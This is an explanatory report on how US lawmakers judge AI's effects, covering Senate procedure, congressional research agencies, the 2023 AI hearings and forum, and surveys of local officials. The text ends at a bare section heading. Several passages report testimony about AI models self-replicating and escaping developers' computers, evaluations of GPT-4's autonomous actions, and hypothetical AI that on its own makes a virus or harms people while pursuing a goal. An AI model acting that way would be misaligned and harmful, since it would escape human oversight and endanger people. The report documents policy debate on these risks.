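# How lawmakers judge AI's effects on work and society, and what decides which questions they take up

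## How Congress takes up a question about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or recognizing a face. Since the chatbot ChatGPT made it widely known in late 2022, members of the United States Congress have had to decide what federal law should do about it. Most of those decisions rest on a guess about how large AI's effects will be. A senator who expects AI to remove a few clerical jobs will want a different bill from one who expects it to remove most office work, and neither can wait for data to show who is right. The 435 representatives and 100 senators, few of whom have technical training, form and voice these guesses in committee hearings, an old procedure in which invited witnesses testify and members speak in short turns.

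*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In May 2023 it covered GPT-4, then the newest model from the company OpenAI, so a senator's remark from that month should be read with that model in mind, not later ones. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Speakers disagree about what "most" and "matches" require, which matters a good deal when someone predicts a date for AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the older phrase "superhuman machine intelligence". *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, such as a world in which everyone is alive but no government can ever again overrule AI systems. Mass unemployment alone does not meet this definition.

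### From a subject to a hearing, and from a hearing to a law

Most of the work happens in standing committees, panels of members from both parties that each cover a fixed area of policy. A Senate bill normally goes to just one of them. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) explains that the Senate's parliamentarian identifies the subject that takes up most of the bill's text, then picks the committee whose written jurisdiction covers it. For example, a bill mainly about trees on private land goes to the Agriculture Committee, and one mainly about trees on federal land goes to Energy and Natural Resources, even though a forest fire can spread from one to the other. AI bills are harder to assign because AI is used in hiring, weapons, medicine and election advertising, so several committees can each claim part of the subject. Tax provisions override the usual rule.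 A bill to tax companies for replacing workers with software would go to the Finance Committee even if the tax filled only one paragraph in fifty pages.

The committee's chair then largely decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office. Citizen Portal, a website that summarizes public meetings, cites a CRS figure of roughly 17,000 bills in a typical cycle. Less than 3% of bills become law, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Federal Legislative History Research*. Because most bills fail, an AI bill's failure is weak evidence of what members think about AI.

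A committee can also hold a hearing without a bill, to look into a subject. Either way, the staff start by writing the chair a memo. It covers the need for the hearing, its scope, the expected outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations", according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides from the Congressional Research Service. If the chair agrees, the staff brief the members a few days ahead and assemble briefing books, which may include news articles, summaries of the testimony and suggested questions. Most committees need only one senator present to hold the hearing.

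Witnesses testify only if a committee invites them. Staff look for candidates and often interview them beforehand. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may invite witnesses from one side only. The minority party has a right to a day of its own witnesses but seldom invokes it formally, since the two parties usually agree on the list. Staff therefore have a good deal of influence over how senators understand AI. AI also poses a particular problem for choosing witnesses, because the people who know the newest systems best tend to work for the companies that sell them.

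Members then question the witnesses, and each committee sets its own order and time limits. Some committees allow five minutes per witness in the first round. In the May 2023 hearing on AI, each senator had seven minutes, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records. Thirteen senators attended, so one full round would take about an hour and a half, including answers, to cover AI's possible effects on the country. Asking each witness on a panel of three two questions can use up most of a senator's turn. Committee staff frequently draft the questions, the Congressional Research Service says, and senators can send more in writing after the hearing.

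A hearing doesn't change the law, and to advance a bill the committee has to hold a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely schedule one unless they expect a majority, and a subcommittee, such as the one that held the May 2023 hearing, cannot send a bill to the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come up. In the Senate, a single member can object to taking up a bill by consent, and overcoming the objection usually takes several days and 60 votes. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. All of this must happen before the two-year Congress ends, when the bill lapses. A bill can also skip the hearing stage, so members may vote on an AI provision that no witness has discussed in front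 of them.

### Who explains the technology to members

The think tank R Street (2018) observed that most members of Congress do not have technical backgrounds and must rely on their staff and Congress's support agencies. It quoted Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin: "Most of us are Gilligan. There aren't a whole lot of professors." (Gilligan, a hapless sailor, and the Professor are castaways in a 1960s television comedy.) R Street found this understandable, since even a member with a science degree cannot know every field.

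A member's nearest help is their personal staff and the committee's staff, who work under great time pressure. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a June 2026 First Branch Forecast newsletter by specialists on Congress, questions whether they have time to search one agency's website after another. They can instead send a question in confidence to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS employs about 596 people, by Citizen Portal's account, and the newsletter reports that it gave 75,000 custom responses in fiscal year 2024, or around 125 per employee, including those who are not analysts. CRS's director, Karen Donfried, described the result at a House hearing in June 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. When an office wants a fully cited memo and the deadline is too short,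 CRS may telephone to ask what the member most urgently needs to know, and then give an answer that should be accurate but will lack detail.

The newsletter First Branch Forecast argues that CRS became afraid to draw conclusions. A 2004 memorandum told staff to stay "neutral" when speaking publicly, and in 2019 the president of the staff union testified that reviewers told some analysts to report only what others had said. If this is still the practice, a senator who asks CRS how many jobs AI will eliminate will get a list of other people's estimates and no help in choosing among them. But much of the newsletter's evidence predates Donfried's appointment in 2024, and the newsletter concedes that it has little beyond anecdotes about how CRS is doing now.

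The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has more scientists to draw on. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 PhDs. The team gave 90 quick consultations in 2024, some within a day, and between 2019 and early 2025 it published 32 technology assessments, which are long studies of a technology and its likely consequences. Two of the six from 2024 dealt with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. But the team covers all of science and includes microbiologists and aerospace engineers, and GAO as a whole is shrinking. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, reports 3,353 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal year 2026 and plans for 3,210 the year after. Brown, GAO's acting head, also says that requests and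 mandates from Congress take up at least 95% of its resources. GAO starts some technology assessments itself, but it mostly works on questions that members have already raised.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an agency that Congress created in 1972 to give early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects. The office produced about 750 studies and papers. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million, and Congress capped its staff at 143 in the office's last decade. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Supporters had found its reports balanced and authoritative, but critics complained that they arrived too late for the pace of legislation, that some were biased, and above all that other agencies could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House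 voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final spending act didn't include any money for it.

GAO's science team has overtaken the old office in headcount, though the office also made heavy use of contractors. Congress now probably lacks speed more than staff. CRS's own trial of AI gives some idea of the lag. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the agency spent two years testing six models on about 1,000 bills, and that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards. The news "stunned" members at the June 2026 hearing, and Representative Julie Johnson of Texas took it as a warning about the accuracy of AI in general. The figure is weak evidence for that because it pools models from a two-year span. AI models go out of date in months, so it shows very little about what the newest one could do on the day of the hearing.

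### What a lawmaker believes, raises and does

People who discuss Congress and AI tend to run three things together. One is belief: how large, how likely or how soon a lawmaker thinks an effect will be. Another is *issue attention*, the share of a lawmaker's questions, speeches and bills that goes to the subject. The last is action, meaning what the lawmaker does about it by pushing a bill, voting or blocking. (Bills straddle the line. Introducing one is a sign of attention, while fighting to get it passed is action.)

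A lawmaker can easily be right about AI's effects and still never take up the question. Imagine a senator from a wheat state who concludes, after an aide briefs her in 2024, that within three years software will do most of the claims processing that insurers in her state now pay people to do. Suppose she is right. She sits on the Agriculture Committee and the Energy Committee. The claims processors live in forty different towns, have lost nothing yet and never write to her, while the wheat growers write every week about fertilizer. She has five minutes at each hearing, and she uses them to ask a question about fertilizer from her briefing book. By the end of the three years, she has not asked a question, made a speech or introduced a bill about AI.

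A member can also act on AI without holding any particular view of how big its effects will be. They can ask about it at every hearing because an aide wrote the question and the hearing is televised, or vote for an AI provision because party leaders attached it to a bill that has to pass.

So a senator's silence does not show that the senator expects little from AI, and each of the three needs its own evidence. Votes and bills are public. For attention, the richest source is hearing transcripts. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compiles records of 32,697 congressional hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, with counts of how often each member spoke. In a trial run on energy policy, the researchers used a list of energy-related words to pick out sentences from one House committee's hearings, then read 1,000 of them by hand. They found that 291 were irrelevant to energy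 policy and another 393 leaned neither way on fossil fuels. A count of how often senators say "AI" would probably also include many irrelevant or neutral mentions. Transcripts can also take years to appear, and a count of spoken questions would leave out Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was not at the May 2023 hearing but sent Altman questions in writing.

Lawmakers' beliefs are the hardest thing to determine. Doing so requires either a survey, and there are few surveys of lawmakers, or a statement specific enough to interpret.

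### A test for "too high" and "too low"

A lawmaker's estimate can be too high or too low only if it is definite enough to turn out wrong. It must make a dated claim about the size, likelihood or timing of some effect, and somebody must later measure that effect. "AI will transform the way we work" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "By the end of 2026, AI will have eliminated a fifth of the country's call-center jobs." That estimate was too high if good figures later put the loss at 5%, and too low if they put it at 40%.

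Many claims will get a third verdict, *not yet decidable*. The predicted date may not have arrived, or nobody may collect the relevant figures. The figures may also show a fall in jobs without showing how much of it AI caused. Other claims depend on a term like AGI, and two honest people could look at the same machine and disagree about whether the prediction had come true. The members who were stunned by CRS's results in June 2026 had presumably expected better, but their expectations can't be scored without a figure from them beforehand.

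Estimates of likelihood are hard to judge afterward, because a single outcome can discredit only someone who was nearly certain. A senator who sees a one-in-ten chance of a major AI-aided attack before the next election is not proved wrong if no attack happens, since the estimate gave that outcome a nine-in-ten chance. Warnings are even harder to judge. A good one may lead people to take precautions that prevent the harm, and the low harm that follows is then weak evidence about whether the original estimate was reasonable.

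The test is least useful for existential risk. Humanity's survival to December 2026 is no evidence against a senator's worry about 2040. But such worries usually rest on claims about the nearer future that can be checked, such as the claim that AI will be able to do a certain kind of work by a certain year.

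## The 2023 Senate hearings on superintelligence, extinction and jobs

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman under oath. About 60 members of Congress had dined with him the night before and asked him questions, according to Axios (2023). Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The hearing lasted almost three hours. Readers can check the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript to see which of AI's effects the senators asked about and which they did not pursue.

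The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, began by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination and voice fraud. Before any witness had spoken, he added that "perhaps the biggest nightmare is the looming new industrial revolution", by which he meant the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

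### The question about Altman's nightmare

Blumenthal also asked the first questions, starting with whether independent laboratories should test AI models and publish something like nutrition labels for them. Altman liked the idea. Blumenthal then returned to jobs, which he had raised in his opening remarks. He read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which he called "really my biggest nightmare, in the long term". He asked Altman what his own biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern.

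Altman answered about jobs, without naming a nightmare or mentioning the sentence that Blumenthal had just read to him. He expected a significant effect on jobs that nobody could predict in detail, and he believed that the jobs that followed would be better. He advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature. He said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, though it would entirely automate some jobs. Reducing the harm, he said, would take action mostly by government.

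Blumenthal then asked Montgomery, who said that AI would change every job and that IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus said that new technologies had always brought new professions, but he thought this one would be different and that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He guessed that AGI was "maybe let's say it's 50 years" away. He also said of Altman, "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment." Marcus pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was, and said they ought to find out.

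Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said that jobs mattered, but that he was more optimistic than Marcus about people finding new things to do. He said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He gave no example of the harm, and nobody asked for one. Blumenthal thanked him, said he hoped other companies would be as forthcoming as OpenAI and IBM, and let the next senator begin.

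The sentence Blumenthal read comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post by Altman, and leaves little room for interpretation. Altman goes on to compare superhuman machine intelligence with an engineered virus. He thinks the virus is more certain to arrive but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas the machine could. While pursuing some unrelated goal, the machine might need resources that people are using and wipe people out, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without bearing them any ill will. The post doesn't mention employment, so "the effect on jobs" was wrong as an account of what Altman had in mind in 2015.

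### Did Blumenthal misunderstand, or steer?

One explanation is that he misunderstood the sentence. Committee staff often draft senators' questions, so he may have read it in a briefing book without seeing the rest of the post. Someone who has spent months hearing about AI in terms of fraud, bias and layoffs could easily take "the continued existence of humanity" as a dramatic way of describing economic upheaval. He also said "you may have had in mind," which is how people talk when they are guessing.

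The other explanation is that he steered the question toward job loss because he already cared about it. The order of events favors this explanation. He had called job loss his biggest nightmare before anyone testified, he announced jobs as his topic before he read the quotation, and he repeated right afterward that jobs were his nightmare. The quotation looks like a lead-in to a question he was going to ask anyway.

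If Blumenthal was trying to steer the hearing away from extinction, he went about it strangely. He could have left the sentence out, but he read it aloud on live television, asked Altman an open question about his worst fear, and gave him a second chance to answer when Marcus objected. Most likely, he already had a strong concern, came across an unfamiliar and rather wild-sounding sentence, and assumed it was about that concern without thinking hard about it.

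Any misunderstanding was also probably minor. Late in the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned that he and Altman had talked in private, and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He could have meant several kinds of danger, but the remark suggests that he did not think layoffs were the whole problem. The exchange is therefore good evidence that Blumenthal focused on jobs, but not that he had considered human extinction and dismissed it.

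Altman deserves at least as much scrutiny here as Blumenthal, because he had written the sentence, knew what it meant, and passed up two invitations to explain it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* took this as reluctance to answer the way he had before. We can only guess at his reasons. The head of a company has an obvious reason to hesitate before telling a Senate panel under oath that his line of work might kill everyone, and he may also have thought that a post about superhuman machines had little to do with GPT-4. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* shows that he did have concrete examples. When a reporter asked him after the hearing what "scary AI" would be, he named AI that could design new pathogens and AI that could hack into computer systems. If he had told Blumenthal this, the senators would have had something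 specific to ask about.

### Kennedy, Hirono, Ossoff and Graham

The larger risk came up several more times that morning, and in most of these exchanges a witness again said something alarming and the senator moved on.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume three hypotheses for the moment. The first was that many "Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence." The second was that this ignorance might not stop Congress from regulating AI with enthusiasm and damaging it. The third was that the AI community probably had a "berserk wing" that could use AI, on purpose or by accident, to kill everybody. Kennedy gave no sign of thinking these assumptions far-fetched, but stating them didn't commit him to believing them. His third hypothesis was about reckless or murderous people with a powerful tool, whereas Altman's 2015 post was about a machine that could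 be dangerous without such people.

Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Montgomery talked about transparency and governance, and Kennedy kept interrupting to ask what she meant ("Governance by whom?"). Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, an agency that could pull products back, and money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI, outside audits, and a set of tests for dangerous abilities. One such test would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from the computers its developer runs it on.

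This was the closest anyone came that day to describing how people might lose control of an AI system. A company would not run such a test unless it thought some future model might pass. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the information. He then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency, to which Altman replied, "I love my current job," and whether he made a lot of money. Kennedy later sent written questions, first asking what factors were most important for Congress to consider in AI legislation. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) begins his reply with the laws that already apply to AI.

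Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), also mentions that before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to carry out "certain autonomous actions". No senator asked which actions these were or what the group had found.

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii got further, starting from a doubt that a licensing scheme could cover something as vast as AI. She was thinking of harmful content such as a fake photograph of Donald Trump under arrest. Altman told her that today's models did not need a licensing agency. He wanted one for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, because AGI would be so powerful. Hirono, the only senator to use the term "AGI" in the hearing, agreed that it could do major harm and asked Marcus what kind of regulation would deal with it. Marcus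 proposed safety reviews like those for drugs and brought up Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model take actions on the internet. He said Auto-GPT frightened him, but the risks he described were to cybersecurity in 2023. Hirono ran out of time soon after.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman exactly which systems a law should cover. Altman suggested that a law could set a threshold for the amount of computing that goes into a model, which is easy to measure but would need regular adjustment. Or it could name abilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. Ossoff then asked about police using AI predictions to get search warrants.

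Without mentioning AGI or extinction, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina backed the toughest proposal of the day, an agency that would license AI tools and could revoke those licenses. He was thinking about social media companies, which a federal law known as Section 230 shields from most lawsuits over what their users post. In his example, a mother complains three times that an app is helping bullies torment her child, the company ignores her, the child dies, and she cannot sue. Graham did not want to repeat that with AI. He noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he thought AI tools should need one too. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators, which Graham found hard to understand for a technology he considered perhaps the most transformative ever.

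With a minute left, Graham asked Altman whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said that people shouldn't allow it. Graham asked whether it could be done. Altman said "Sure," and the time ran out. Both men supported licensing, but Graham argued for it with the examples of a dead child and a faulty ladder, while Altman was thinking about AGI. If Graham had voted for licensing, the vote would therefore have been very little evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

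### Durbin's doubts, and what the hearing left out

Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, was more worried about the Senate's ability to respond than about any particular harm. In his opening remarks he asked whether AI was a bigger version of earlier technologies or different in kind, and said the experts he had heard thought it was different. He then said that Congress was not designed for rapid technological change and that the Senate was meant to slow things down. After hearing Altman and Marcus describe the dangers, he told them he was not sure Congress would respond "quickly and with enough expertise".

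Other senators shared the doubt. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed a commission that could. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that Congress could set up ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise of their own. Even if Congress handed the question to an agency, it would still have to judge how much money and expertise the agency needs, and that again depends on how large lawmakers expect AI's effects to be.

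In the second round of questions, Blumenthal asked Marcus when self-aware AI would arrive. Marcus had no idea, and thought that AI able to improve itself substantially could be two years away or twenty. A few minutes later he remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He was right, but he wasn't complaining much, since he added that he didn't think the technology was there yet. Altman, whose own words had raised the subject of extinction, said it was appropriate that the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks. He added that people also needed to discuss what would come with more capable systems, which might not be "super far" away.

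Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, read out a list he had been keeping of AI's potential harms: job losses, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior, manipulation of their opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but moved on without waiting for an answer to ask about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying the letter asked only for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but that he preferred safety tests to a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal opposed a full stop because foreign rivals would carry on, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said nobody was going to pause. The senators thus judged the most drastic policy proposed by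 whether it was feasible, without discussing whether the danger would justify it.

Jobs and extinction each got only a few minutes of the hearing. Jobs pushed extinction aside in the one exchange that people remember, but the full transcript doesn't show this happening throughout the hearing. After Blumenthal's first turn, no senator asked how many people AI would put out of work. Hawley had job losses at the top of his list, citing a report that IBM might cut 7,800 positions because of AI, and Welch mentioned economic transformation in passing. Otherwise the senators asked about elections, privacy, copyright, lawsuits and the power of large companies, and in some cases about songwriters, local newspapers or small languages. They already had bills on many of these subjects, or at least years of hearings about social media, while jobs and extinction were new topics.

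### July 2023: superhuman AI gets its own questions

Ten weeks later, on July 25, the same subcommittee heard three witnesses who took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did some of the research behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had spent much of the previous decade on how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, which he called the problem of control. Only five senators came, compared with thirteen in May, and four of them asked questions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

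Blumenthal's opening statement was quite different from the one in May, and he now separated the dangers of extinction and job loss, which he had merged then. He said the word he kept hearing from people in Connecticut and elsewhere was "scary", and that they were focused on an out-of-control AI that copies itself and perhaps creates a pandemic virus. He thought the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears with good reason, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs," he said, again calling job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

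Amodei divided AI's risks into short, medium and long term and concentrated on the medium term. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them. Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away and now thought it could be years or decades away. Russell reminded the senators that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and said humanity had failed to respond seriously.

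Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, he said. He raised superhuman AI in the second round. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he told the witnesses. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." He asked whether people could develop countermeasures against an AI that decided by itself to make a virus, keep Joe Biden from a second term or poison Washington's water supply.

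Two of the witnesses' answers show that Blumenthal had overstated their agreement. Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and that it could still take a couple of decades. Amodei stood by two to three years for biological risks and put truly autonomous AI later than that, though maybe not by much. Blumenthal had also said in his opening statement that the witnesses' estimate for biological dangers was two years, and added that it might be less. After understating Altman's warning in May, he overstated the witnesses' warnings in July. His "perhaps just a couple of years" is also one of the few remarks by a senator in 2023 that gave an approximate date, about 2025.

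On the countermeasures themselves, the witnesses were more helpful than reassuring:

- Amodei wanted money for measurement first, because regulators who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will end up rubber-stamping it.
- Bengio reckoned that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. For the remaining risk, he wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defenses, so that the world would be covered if one of the governments stopped being democratic.
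- Russell doubted that any government could match the companies' spending, which he put at about $10 billion a month. He preferred to make companies spend on safety themselves by forcing them to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could prove it would not happen again.

Blumenthal had read that Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models for self-replication, and he drew the inference that Kennedy had not drawn in May: "apparently you share the concern that these systems may get out of control". He asked whether the law should require a way to shut an AI system down. Amodei said yes, because sooner or later a test would pass an unsafe model. Blumenthal also asked about Auto-GPT, a duty to report dangerous incidents, the qualifications that model testers should have, and models that anyone can download. Amodei said Auto-GPT was not very capable yet but was an early sign of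 what was coming. On downloadable models, Bengio wanted potentially dangerous ones carefully evaluated before anyone released them, and Amodei warned that a developer loses all control over a model after such a release.

His questions changed considerably between May and July. In May he asked one question about superhuman AI and turned it into a question about jobs. In July he asked several about superhuman AI, each building on an answer or on something he had read, and did not ask how many jobs AI would eliminate. He had also been wary of new agencies in May, but by July he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed one, with a research budget for countermeasures.

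It is less clear why he changed. His constituents' fears and ten weeks of reading may have contributed, but the choice of witnesses probably explains much of it. Inviting Russell meant hearing about control, just as inviting IBM's privacy officer meant hearing about transparency. His colleagues heard the same testimony and mostly kept to their own subjects. Hawley said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which a few corporations and governments control AI, and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, computer chips from Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT for as little as $1.46 an hour. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake political videos and phone scams, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and musicians. But Hawley ended by asking each witness what Congress should do right away, and Amodei told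 him that without restraints on AI by 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time".

### December 2023: a forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were not enough for AI and announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists his topics, with "workforce" and "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as separate items. The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, covered doomsday scenarios. It was the first of these Senate meetings devoted entirely to long-term risk, and it was held behind closed doors, as Axios (2023) noted in a preview. Schumer's remarks and the participants' written statements are public, but there is no public transcript, so outsiders can't check who asked what. Blumenthal was not among the forum's four Senate hosts.

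Schumer's questions were more direct than anything in the May hearing. In his opening remarks, which his office published as Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, he asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans. He wanted to know how many more breakthroughs on the scale of ChatGPT stood between the present and superintelligent AI, what would happen as AI systems dealt more with each other and less with human supervisors, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed AGI down. The first hour was for risks and the second for solutions. He wanted the discussion "concrete and sober", and he asked the guests to spare him the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons. (Senators and witnesses had compared AI with nuclear technology in both May and July.)

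He also spoke of "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI" as though they were one thing, a "digital god". They are different, because AGI could put many people out of work without being able to overpower them. A senator who merges the two is likely to treat AGI only as a doomsday threat and leave it out of discussions of employment, the opposite of Blumenthal's mistake in May.

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists fifteen outside participants, including Bengio and Russell again, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI. Participants disagreed about how seriously to take the danger of an AI catastrophe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023), who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies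 this danger, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI and that the policy approach of the last fifty years would not work. Andrew Ng, who runs an investment fund for AI companies, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), speaking for a technology policy think tank, called it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

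Two hours later, Schumer thought everyone could agree on four points (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). First, AI can do great good and great harm. Second, competition from open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models, could help with safety if the leading companies became more open. Third, the government must enforce guardrails against short-term and long-term risks. Fourth, research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, is "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems", so the government should quickly support it.

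It is hard to believe that everyone agreed. Bengio had told the July hearing that releasing potentially dangerous models openly opens the door to bad actors, and Ng and Omaar had come to argue that the fear behind the fourth point was exaggerated. The statement is better evidence that Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was willing by the end of 2023 to say publicly that AI poses an existential risk and that the government should pay attention to it. He did not say how large he thought the risk was. He told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many AI experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, the subject he called one of the most critical and urgent was national security, the afternoon's topic.

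Altman did not testify to Congress again until May 2025. The senators were friendly, the hearing was about beating China, and Altman asked them not to let ill-considered regulation slow American companies down (Fortune, 2025). He had already raised this concern in 2023, when Welch asked him what could go wrong with the licensing agency he was recommending. The first danger he named was that it might let China get ahead.

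## What surveys and briefings show about lawmakers' knowledge of AI

Most members of Congress do not appear in the transcripts of the 2023 hearings. To learn what lawmakers in general know and expect, researchers and campaigners have sent them questionnaires, searched their public statements and visited their offices. Local officials, state legislators and British MPs answered most of the questionnaires, and very few went to Congress. Nobody seems to have published a poll asking members of Congress how large they expect AI's effects to be.

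### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The largest survey covered elected officials in counties, cities and townships. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to two groups: 524 officials in 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's first testimony. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, drew both samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents. The questions covered AI's effects on 17 things between 2025 and 2050. Each official saw a random selection of these and answered on a five-point scale, for example from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

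Respondents were mostly pessimistic. Across both rounds, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, 59% expected more political polarization, and 53% expected a weaker American democracy. 48% thought AI would leave their community with fewer jobs, while 17% thought it would bring more. They were more hopeful about innovation, which 62% expected to increase, and more expected AI to grow the national economy (38%) than to shrink it (24%). On many questions, at least a fifth said they didn't know.

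The jobs figure shows whether officials expect AI to remove local jobs, but not how many, so nobody can judge whether their expectations are too high or too low. An official who expects AI to remove 2% of local jobs by 2050 counts the same as one who expects it to remove half. None of the survey's 17 items covered extinction or loss of control, so it provides no evidence of officials' views on either.

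Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the rounds, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the 17 expectations. Taken at face value, the year of ChatGPT made officials more supportive of regulating AI but didn't change the effects they expected it to have.

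Officials seem to have become gloomier about AI in general and keener to regulate it, while their views of particular effects changed too little for the survey to detect. Each official saw only some of the items, so a question about local effects got roughly 300 answers per round, few enough to miss a shift of about five points. The researchers also corrected for running many tests at once, which makes real changes harder to detect. On a separate question about AI's overall effect up to the year 2100, the share of officials expecting a positive effect fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%. That question also measured the outcome of an experiment within the survey, so what officials had read just beforehand may have affected their answers.

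Different people answered in each round, and those who answered may care more about AI than those who didn't. Hatz and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to state or federal lawmakers.

### The parties share the worry and split on the remedy

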